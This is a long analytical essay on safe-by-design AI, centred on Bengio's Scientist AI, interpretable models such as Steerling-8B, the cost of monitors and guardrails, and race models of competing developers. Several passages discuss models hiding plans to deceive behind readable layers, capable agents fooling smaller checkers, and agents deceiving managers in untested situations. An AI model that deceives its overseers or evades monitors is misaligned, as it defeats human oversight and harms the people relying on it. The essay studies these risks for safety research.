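Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, matching a model that took 20,000 H100-hours in the pretraining experiment would take 2 million to 20 million H100-hours. The researchers have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

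They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A sparse model that covered only deception, for example, might be affordable. But it would only help developers inspect a conventional model, and they would still have to correct any problems they found.

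### Routing predictions through named concepts

The San Francisco company Guide Labs makes only the last part of the network readable, which costs much less. Its model Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. To train it, the company first built a library of about 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects such as politics to a sarcastic tone, and used software to label the training text with them. A layer near the end of the network must then express its result in terms of concepts, and the score for each possible next token is a sum:

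score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model found on its own. The residual is whatever the concepts don't capture.

In an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is about to write "glucose". The named concept "diabetes" adds 3.1 to the score, the named concept "clinical tone" adds 0.6, discovered concepts add 1.4, and the residual adds 0.5. An engineer who switches off "diabetes" knows the score will fall by exactly 3.1. By the company's measure, concepts account for 91% of this prediction, but named concepts account for only 66%. The actual average for Steerling-8B was about 88%, which also includes discovered concepts that nobody has named. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because, in smaller trials, models without it were clearly less capable.

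Even a named concept may not mean what its label suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. More importantly, the billions of weights that determine which concepts to activate are as hard to read as in any other model. If they contained a plan to deceive the user, the concept layer might show only politeness and a clinical tone. The company doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

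The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and its share would shrink in a larger model. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, with training budgets spanning a factor of 1,000, and concluded that the efficiency loss was small and did not grow with scale. They did not make this comparison at 8 billion parameters, where they could only compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models.

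| Model | Base model, average of seven tests | Instruction-tuned, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models had between 2 and 16 times as much training computation, so the table doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling-8B's main training run also included little mathematics and code. But after instruction tuning it trailed the three strongest models by about 20 points, and the small-model comparison doesn't show how much of that gap more training would close. Steerling-8B is by far the largest test of a readable language model covered here, with a main run of about 161,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100s. The nearest thing to a commercial product is Clarity, a platform built on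 the model and offered by invitation as a research preview (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

### Reading a fault and fixing it

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that an auditor find the concepts behind a harmful output, then suppress them while the model runs. This works only if someone does the audit and identifies the right concepts, and if suppressing them changes the output.

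Adding a concept inside the model does not reliably make it appear in the text. Madsen and colleagues tested this by having another model judge the output for content and fluency. After special training for this task, Steerling-8B scored 1.15 out of 2. An earlier checkpoint had scored 1.16 when the researchers named the concept in the prompt instead.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the model's mistakes on a medical task. When asked which patients in 400 short cases needed urgent care, the model caught 51 of the 144 dangerous cases. On the cases that doctors had written for the study, adjusting the concepts most associated with danger fixed 17 of 85 missed emergencies but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Adjusting random concepts fixed 26 and spoiled 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. Strangely, the danger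 concepts worked best when turned off, which suggests that the changes were mostly disrupting the model.

The test may understate Steerling-8B's ability, because it was run before Guide Labs introduced the instruction-tuned version. But Basu and colleagues found a similar problem in an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen caught only 45% of the emergencies, although a simple classifier that read its internal activity ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. The best attempt to use that internal information to correct the model's answers fixed 24% of the missed emergencies but made 6% of the correct answers wrong.

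The 98% probably overstates how well the classifier detects danger. Doctors had written most of the dangerous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patients' messages, so a classifier that only recognised doctors' writing would have been right about 80% of the time. Even so, the result suggests that a clinic could make better use of a readable signal by leaving the model unchanged and having a nurse check every case the classifier flags.

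For most AI systems, software would have to do that checking. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts for each token, so a 1,000-token answer can involve 160,000 contributions, which nobody will read by hand. That software is a monitor, which is a post-hoc fix. It should work better on a network built to be readable, but the network's structure gives no reason to expect safe behaviour if the monitor is switched off.

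## Capability and cost compared with current models

Adopting Scientist AI would require a developer to give up more than filtering data or adding a concept layer would. The developer would have to stop training with outcome rewards, which helped turn models that continue text into agents that finish jobs. If the resulting system does those jobs less well, few customers will want it, however little it costs. Even if it does them equally well, someone will still have to pay for the converted data, a new training run and the checking.

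### The case that agents win

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent also carries it out. His example was Google Maps, which lists routes and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will beat them in the market.

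The argument about products is mostly that people are slow. If an AI system and the person who approves its work each take ten minutes, making the AI infinitely fast would only halve the total time. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

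This is a good argument against selling a Predictor on its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and Bengio accepts that businesses want them. But the argument is weaker against his longer-term plan, in which the Scaffold consults the Predictor automatically and nobody has to approve each step.

When asked for the best plan, a tool AI may also recommend that the user let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is usually an exceptionally effective resource available to the user. An honest Predictor could give this advice without any hidden goal, simply because it was true.

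Branwen makes a more ambitious argument about intelligence, that a system can learn more from less data if it can choose what to look at, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. In clinical trials, for example, researchers who adjust the design as results come in can sometimes gain 50% or more in efficiency over a simple fixed design. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except answering.

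The proof is about the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which kind of system a developer can train better with a given budget. Branwen admits that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. He also uses "action" broadly enough to include choices that Scientist AI allows.

| Choice | Example | Would Scientist AI allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to process | Attention in a neural network | Yes |
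| How to train | Learning rate, choice of training examples | Yes, if judged by fit to the fixed dataset |
| Which new data to collect | Experiments | In the Scaffold, with the results kept for a later training run |
| Which actions earn a reward | Trial and error in the world | No |

Much of Branwen's evidence concerns attention, which a Predictor built on today's networks would also have. Scientist AI does give up trial and error, and it has to wait longer to learn from experiments. Branwen calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but "the least bad way to learn how to control something complex".

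### What trial and error adds

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

It's less clear whether the training taught the model new mathematics or made it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models solved more when given hundreds of tries.

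That result is encouraging for Bengio, because a Predictor is supposed to be good at recognising a correct answer. If a base model solves a problem once in 50 tries on average, it has a 98% chance of finding a correct answer at least once in 200 tries, and the Scaffold could use the Predictor to pick it out. But the developer then pays for 200 attempts and 200 checks, where a model trained by reinforcement learning might need one attempt. With reinforcement learning, the developer pays for the search once, during training, rather than again for every customer, though the network might also learn to propose good answers in some other way.

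Repeated attempts also work much better for mathematics than for office work, because an agent can discard failed proofs but can't send a client 200 versions of an email. Both studies date from 2025 and used problems that take a person minutes or hours. Reinforcement learning on longer jobs may well produce abilities that a base model wouldn't show in any number of attempts.

### Bengio's reply

Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power. The Predictor would learn from logs of other agents' work, such as thousands of attempts to book flights on a website, instead of by trial and error. Bengio compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings work and uses that knowledge to choose actions.

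Logs have the advantage that computers produce them in enormous numbers, and what happened after a click is a fact, not somebody's opinion. They also have three weaknesses:

- They cover the situations other agents got into. A new agent that makes a different mistake on page two of the booking form may reach a page that none of them ever saw.
- They mix causes with symptoms. If agents run their tests twice mainly when the code looks bad, running tests twice will appear to cause failure. The Predictor has to learn what an action would do, which takes more than noticing what usually accompanies it.
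- The most useful logs come from the most capable agents, and their developers trained those agents by reinforcement learning. Scientist AI might therefore always be learning from the previous generation of the systems it is supposed to replace, if their owners share the logs at all.

The system would also need retraining or fine-tuning to learn what happened after it acted. Bengio hopes to use methods other researchers develop for continual learning, the updating of a model's weights as new information arrives. Some of these methods should carry over, but any that reward a model for the results of its actions would violate consequence invariance.

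The second part of the reply is to put action in the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system without agency would be outcompeted, and answer that the whole system can search, run code and gather information while the Predictor stays non-agentic. Because the records include past uses of tools, the Predictor can also learn what a tool is likely to return. This shows that the system could act, but not that it would act as well as a model trained to act.

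Bengio's third claim is that causal reasoning will make the system better at unfamiliar tasks. A booking site's layout may change, but the reasons payments fail mostly stay the same, so a model that has learned those reasons should cope better with the new layout. He also expects the Explainer's structured reasoning to help, because an ordinary chain of thought can sound plausible without making sense.

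Wiblin was sceptical, saying that companies would already be investing in honest training if it made models more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too busy competing to consider a different recipe. He published it in July 2026, which weakens the first explanation, though only five months have passed. A better reason for doubt is that agents learn about causes too. Reinforcement learning lets them run millions of small experiments, such as clicking a button and seeing what happens.

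### A theorem about agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its surroundings work. They showed that if an agent does well enough on such tasks, its choices can be used to estimate the chance that each action leads to each possible next situation.

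Their proof includes a way to extract those chances. Suppose a "submit" button works 80% of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for its next 100 clicks: at most k of them work, or more than k do. Its first action shows which goal it has picked. If k is 60, a competent agent will aim for "more than 60", and if k is 95, for "at most 95". The value of k at which it switches, around 80, gives an estimate of how often the button works.

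If the true chance is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can string together and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible, as a proportion. For the button, with P at 80%, the limits are as follows.

| Sub-goals (n) | Shortfall (δ) | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
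| 2 | 10% | 60 |
| 101 | 10% | 6 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 2 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 6 |

Even the agent in the last row must have learned a lot about the button, though it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could.

The theorem supports Bengio's case in one way, because developers who train on rewards can't avoid the work of learning a world model, so that work is not unique to Scientist AI. Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting world models from capable agents for use in safety checks, which might remove some of the work of writing them for guaranteed safe AI.

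But the theorem derives a world model from an agent, and Bengio needs to do the reverse. An accurate world model is enough in principle to plan for any well-defined goal, but the planning may take more computing than anyone has. For example, the rules of chess are a perfect world model of the game, but a beginner who has memorised them still loses to a grandmaster.

The original proof also covers only a simple kind of world, with finitely many situations, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to worlds with hidden information and to agents that act partly at random, and shows that the agent needs to handle fewer goals than the original proof required. It still proves only that general agents contain world models, not that a world model is enough to make a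 general agent. Neither proof shows that an agent uses its world model to plan, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need one.

The experiment tested learning from logs on a small scale. Agents were trained on records of random behaviour in an invented world with 20 situations and five actions, and those trained on longer records could reach more distant goals. However, random behaviour soon covers a world that small, whereas random clicking would almost never book a flight.

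The formula also shows that a Predictor has to estimate rare events more accurately than an agent does. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, an agent with 101 sub-goals and a 10% shortfall could be wrong by about half a percentage point, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore perform its tasks well with almost no ability to estimate the probability of rare disasters, which is what a guardrail is for. Some of the computing used for a Predictor would go toward accuracy that customers never notice.

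### The target is moving

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

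If a team had taken 13 months to match the best agent of October 2025, its product would now complete 1 of every 40 projects, while its competitor would complete 16 or 17. No safe-by-design system seems to have a score on this index. A Predictor by itself would score zero, because clients want a finished video or spreadsheet and a Predictor only returns probabilities.

A guardrail around an existing agent would preserve much of the agent's score, depending on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 500 actions, that the guardrail wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, and that one block ruins the project. Only 61% of projects would finish without a false alarm, and a score of 41.3% would fall to 25%. With one false alarm in 10,000 actions, the score would be 39%. An agent that can find another way after a block would lose less. Still, a guardrail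 for long jobs has to be far more accurate than one for a chatbot, where a false alarm spoils one reply.

### What the developer would pay for

Contextualization would add to the cost of preparing data, because it would probably need a language model to read the training text and rewrite it as records. Training a model takes roughly three times as much computing per token as running it. If the labelling model were as large as the new one, and read and wrote each token once, the conversion would cost about two-thirds as much as the training run. With a labelling model a tenth of the size, it would cost about 7% as much. Adding sources and dates would lengthen the records and raise the cost somewhat, but the developer could reuse them to train several models. A smaller labelling model would also make more mistakes, which would end up in the Predictor's training data.

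Bengio told Wiblin that he doesn't expect the cost of training to differ significantly from today's. He would keep the same networks and basic training algorithm and change only the objective and the data. This is plausible for the cost of each training step, but he and his colleagues haven't settled on an objective, and a step will take more compute than in ordinary pretraining if the network has to evaluate several latent statements for each record. Nobody knows how many steps it would take to reach a given ability.

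Even at the same price, a developer that already has a good model would be paying for a second one. Bengio estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data would be much cheaper, and he thinks the result would probably be safe. But it would lose the mathematical guarantee, because the safety bound assumes training starts from random weights, and an existing model has already learned to imitate people. If fine-tuning, he would prefer to start from a base model that hasn't been through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning seems the most likely route to a first product, so the theorem may well not cover the first Scientist AI on sale.

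Wiblin suggested that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing, because the developer would have to build two models, and Bengio agreed. Once the system is in use, every check also costs money, and running both models on every call would roughly double the computing for each call. As an illustration, if a company charges 100 for an agent's work and spends 50 on computing, doubling the computing would raise that expense to about 100, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses.

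| Checker | Cost of checking | Left from a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| Costs as much as the agent, checks every call | 50 | 0 |
| Costs a tenth as much, checks every call | 5 | 45 |
| Costs as much as the agent, checks one call in ten | 5 | 45 |

Running a same-size checker on every call removes the whole margin of 50, and the company would have to raise its price from 100 to 150 to restore it. A checker that costs a tenth as much leaves a margin of 45, which most companies could accept, but a capable agent is more likely to fool a smaller checker. Using the same-size checker on one call in ten costs the same but leaves the other nine unchecked, so it only makes sense if a cheap filter, such as a list of dangerous commands, can identify the calls that most need checking.

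The expensive checker could add less cost than it seems to. If a company already uses a full-size model as a monitor, the checker would replace that expense. A checker also mostly reads, which usually costs less per token than writing output one token at a time, as an agent must.

Sampling explanations, by contrast, raises the cost. If the Explainer proposes five latent statements and the system averages over ten samples, each sample takes five calls for the statements and one for the answer, so each check takes 60 calls. Using this method for every check would raise the cost of the small checker from 5 to 300. If the system used it only for the hardest 5% of checks, the total cost would be about 20 and the company would keep 30. Current reasoning models also use a lot of computing on hard questions, so the cost difference for a difficult judgement may be smaller than it appears here.

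Withheld answers also reduce revenue. If the guardrail in the third row withheld 4% of results and customers didn't pay for those, the company would lose 4 in revenue after already paying for the computing, and would keep 41. It would lose more if customers left. Some refusals would be worth the lost revenue because they prevent lawsuits or more serious harm. Customers would also mind some refusals more than others. A programmer whose agent stops halfway through a job has paid for an unfinished program, while a forecaster who hears "about 50%" has still learned something.

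### Falling prices

Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the extra cost of a safer design may amount to a delay. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. Prices have fallen even faster. At a factor of four, a checker that doubles the cost of a task puts the buyer six months behind, and a design ten times as expensive puts them about 20 months behind. Weight-sparse networks would put them three to five years behind.

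How much falling costs help a safer design depends on the buyer. A hospital that wants an AI system to check prescriptions needs a certain level of ability, and has little reason to want more once a safer design reaches that level at an acceptable price. A developer competing to have the best coding agent gains no advantage, because its rivals' costs fall just as fast, and a design that needs twice as much computing as theirs will still need twice as much next year. Rivals can also spend the savings on larger models. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues.

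### The tests LawZero has planned

Two experiments that Bengio described to Wiblin could replace some of this guesswork. In the first, LawZero would use the Scientist AI objective and contextualized data to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch. It would compare the capability and honesty of each with those of an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same underlying text. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure deception and capability throughout the training. Bengio hopes deception will fall steadily without a loss of capability.

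LawZero has already run into a problem with the second experiment. Most of the open-weight models it tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had overfitted them to those tests. A lower score would therefore not show that the new objective had made the model less capable. Bengio is confident that this problem can be solved. As a control, LawZero could fine-tune a second copy of the model on ordinary text for the same number of steps and compare the two. It could also write new test questions.

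The benchmark finding seems to be the only result so far. LawZero does not appear to have published either comparison, and it says in its explanation of Scientist AI for general readers that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

The small comparison shouldn't be expensive. Each full run in the experiment on text about well-behaved AI took about 20,000 H100-hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, or $60,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Converting the data and repeating the run several times might raise the total to $600,000, which LawZero could still afford. Engineering is more likely to be the obstacle. Bengio says he needs more research engineers as well as more computing, and there is no finished pipeline to produce the data.

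Customers don't buy base models, so beating one at answering questions would be little evidence that a Scientist AI could compete commercially. A more useful test would compare the small Scientist AI with the same open-weight model after reinforcement learning. It would include tasks that require using a computer and count all the computing on both sides, including the data conversion and the sampled explanations. A Predictor that scored within a few points of the other model would be a serious reason to try a larger Predictor. If it matched the other model on questions but failed at the computer tasks, that would suggest logs are a poor substitute for practice, at least at that size.

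### Who is paying

LawZero has enough money for experiments like these but far too little to train a frontier model. Bengio told Wiblin that it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and Be Giant puts its starting funds at $40 million. Bengio was negotiating with several governments and expected the total to reach hundreds of millions soon. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI at scale, but didn't say how much.

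The largest technology companies spend far more. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or $35 million every 25 minutes. Much of this money goes on data centres that serve existing customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending. But the full agent Bengio has in mind would need about as much computing and as large a network as the best current models. He says his non-profit couldn't build it, so companies, governments or much larger donors would have to.

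Private investors have funded at least one alternative to the standard training approach. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion before it had a product, about 30 times LawZero's philanthropic funding. But AMI Labs is offering investors a new capability, machines that understand the physical world well enough to work in factories and hospitals, with guardrails as part of the design. It is also avoiding direct competition with language models, so it doesn't have to match them at writing code before it can sell anything.

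The frontier companies fund some of this research. MONA came from Google DeepMind, the weight-sparse networks from OpenAI, and the proofs about open-source libraries from Anthropic and Theorem. These projects are small next to the companies' main products. Of the three, only MONA changes how a developer rewards a model, by no longer rewarding a step for its later outcomes. It is still a form of reinforcement learning, which Bengio's proposal would give up entirely. The backers of his proposal include philanthropists and NVIDIA, which would sell the hardware for either kind of training. They also include two government research funders, Canada's NSERC and Britain's ARIA, which Bengio and colleagues thank in their paper.

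## Why competing developers may not switch

The largest AI companies could pay for a full-scale trial of Scientist AI with a few days' capital spending, yet none seems to have started one. A developer has to consider its rivals as well as its budget. If a developer is more likely to lose the market with a safer design, it may keep its current training method even while believing that the method is dangerous.

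### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as leadership of the market for AI agents. (The numbers are invented.) Each developer that keeps the current recipe adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would destroy the prize for both. Two developers with the same recipe are equally likely to win. A developer that switches to a safer design stops adding to the risk, but if it switches alone, its chance of winning falls to 30%. The expected payoff is

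chance of no disaster × chance of winning × 100

If both keep the current recipe, each can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. If only one switches, the risk falls to 10%, and the switcher gets 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27 while its rival gets 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. If both switch, the risk disappears and each gets 50.

| One developer's payoff | Rival keeps the current recipe | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the current recipe | 40 | 63 |
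| It switches | 27 | 50 |

A developer's payoff is 13 higher if it keeps the current recipe, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore keep it and get 40, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if they switched together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Bengio described the companies' situation in those terms to 80,000 Hours.

Now suppose the safer design is just as capable. A lone switcher still wins half the time, so it gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, more than the 40 it gets by staying. If its rival has already switched, it gets 50 by switching and 45 by staying. Switching is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a developer that cares only about its own profit would switch.

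A developer could still gain by switching to a safer design that is slightly less competitive. A lone switcher's payoff is 90 times its chance of winning, so it breaks even at about 44%, and the threshold is the same if the rival has already switched. These developers would accept a drop of nearly six percentage points in their chance of winning, but not a drop of 20. No experiment yet shows whether Scientist AI would keep a lone switcher's chance above the threshold.

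The break-even chance also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks current training methods are. If each developer adds only one percentage point of risk, the break-even chance rises to 49.5%. Two companies with the same profit motive could therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about the risk.

### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a similar argument with a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is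 as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

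| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, while a larger μ reduces it because skimping on safety then gains a team relatively little. Raising μ from 1 to 2 would cut the 50% in the table to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little, and a safe design with no loss of capability would be one such approach.

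A partial improvement in safety might reduce risk less than expected. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which companies can trade safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how competition can then cancel out a safety breakthrough. Suppose a new guardrail halves the risk of letting an agent work unsupervised for an hour. The company could keep the one-hour limit and have the lower risk, or it could let the agent work for an afternoon at the old risk and sell more. Companies stop making this trade only when extra performance becomes too expensive to pursue. In the model, a small safety gain may therefore fail to reduce risk where a large one would succeed, which is a reason to want the full Scientist AI agent and not only the guardrail.

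One developer's switch wouldn't make its rival more careful in the two-developer game, but in some other models it can. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.) As more firms enter, each puts more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. For example, a firm will race if racing is worth −10 to it but staying out is worth −25 because the others would race anyway. A firm in this model can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to a slower, safer course (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026).

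The effect is weaker in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In that paper, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. If only one company holds back, the others slow down less than they would under the shared limit, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

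The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a published scenario, setting the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model's own finding is that removing the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. These shares are smaller if each company is first made to count the whole industry's risk, so the contest's exact importance depends on which change is made first.

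*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, the higher the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when this risk is low, while at high risk restraint is stable but racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can last, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

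Openness helps restraint in this model because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond before the rival builds a lead. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. The assumption that firms can respond seems closer to an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

All of these models use assumed numbers, and they concern speed or spending more than a change of design. The companies' recent behaviour fits none of them perfectly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress across the industry, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.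 Developers are sometimes willing to give up speed for safety, even without a binding rule. But the measures Berkowitz describes are a slower pace, outside evaluators and government testing, none of which changes how AI systems are trained.

### Barriers that remain at equal cost

Lost performance may not be the main obstacle to switching. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness as one important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but possibly less than half of what determines feasibility. In the two-developer game, a developer that switches with no capability loss gains only 5, so any one-off switching cost above 5 would restore the original result, in which neither developer switches.

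**Trials are uncertain.** Suppose a trial costs 4 and has a 30% chance of showing that the safer design is just as capable. If it succeeds and the result becomes public, both developers switch and each gains 10 (from 40 to 50). The expected gain is 3 for each developer, so neither would pay for the trial alone, even though their combined expected gain of 6 exceeds its cost. Keeping the result secret wouldn't help, since a developer that switches alone gains only 5. If the trial cost 2, either developer would gain by paying for it alone, but each would still prefer that the other pay.

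*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI and finds a similar problem. Firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. No AI company seems to have given this as its reason for not trying Scientist AI, so for now this explanation is only theoretical.

**Staff attention is scarce.** There is some second-hand evidence for this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, judging by his conversations with people at the leading companies, they are so focused on short-term survival that their attention goes to small changes to the current recipe. "It's not even money; it's attention", he said. Bengio has a design to promote, but his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had a similar impression of a frantic pace from reading what the companies publish, and doubted that they could find time to consider even good experimental results.

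Wiblin also gave the example of a leading company that moves 20% of its staff to a new design. Until the design works, an equally large rival has 25% more people improving the old one. If the trial fails, the company can borrow money to cover the loss, but it can't easily get back the months its best engineers spent on it.

**Developers' tools and skills fit the current training recipe.** Bengio says that a different recipe would require investment in people and code. Scientist AI would keep today's neural networks and basic training algorithm, so a developer that switched to it would discard less of its existing work than with most alternatives. But the developer would have little use for its reward models, its automatic graders, or what its staff have learned about making reinforcement learning work. It would have to build a contextualization pipeline instead.

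Benchmarks can also favour the existing design, as LawZero's trouble with overfitted open-weight models suggests. Nobody seems to have measured how much skill and software a company would lose by switching. A guardrail avoids much of this problem because a company can add it without replacing its agent, which Bengio gives as a reason for building the guardrail first.

**Buyers can't observe safety.** A hospital can check whether an AI agent schedules its nurses correctly, but not whether the agent would deceive its managers in a situation that has never come up. If two agents behave identically in every demonstration, the hospital has no reason to pay more for the safer one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the general point about product accidents that the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the efficient level.

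*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer sells nothing if it is found out. Suppose an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe competitor. It gets 60% of the market if nobody finds out, compared with 50% if it had also been safe. Cutting corners therefore increases its expected market share only if the chance of exposure is below one in six.

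The evidence from an AI company is strongest for this barrier. Anthropic missed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, and METR's reviewers were not confident in the company's methods even after reading an internal report. Customers who see only sales material have much less information to judge by.

Companies have a reason not to publish what they know. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) presents a model in which a warning about a dangerous technology also reveals that the technology is within reach, so competitors speed up. In the model, developers with a valuable lead therefore withhold true warnings more often than others do.

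**Other people bear much of the harm.** In the game so far, a disaster costs each developer only its share of the prize. Suppose it also costs the developer an extra amount L, for example in compensation. In the first version of the game, where a lone switcher's chance of winning falls to 30%, switching alone lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which saves the developer 0.1 × L on average. That is more than the 13 it gives up by switching only if L is above 130. If a disaster did 10,000 of damage but the developer had to pay only 100 of it, the developer would keep the current recipe.

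The 2026 break-ins show that such harms reach outsiders, but they don't show how much the companies discounted these harms when choosing their training methods. Laws could make developers pay for more of the harm, and in June 2026 Amodei asked for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation.

### Developers' reasons for keeping the recipe

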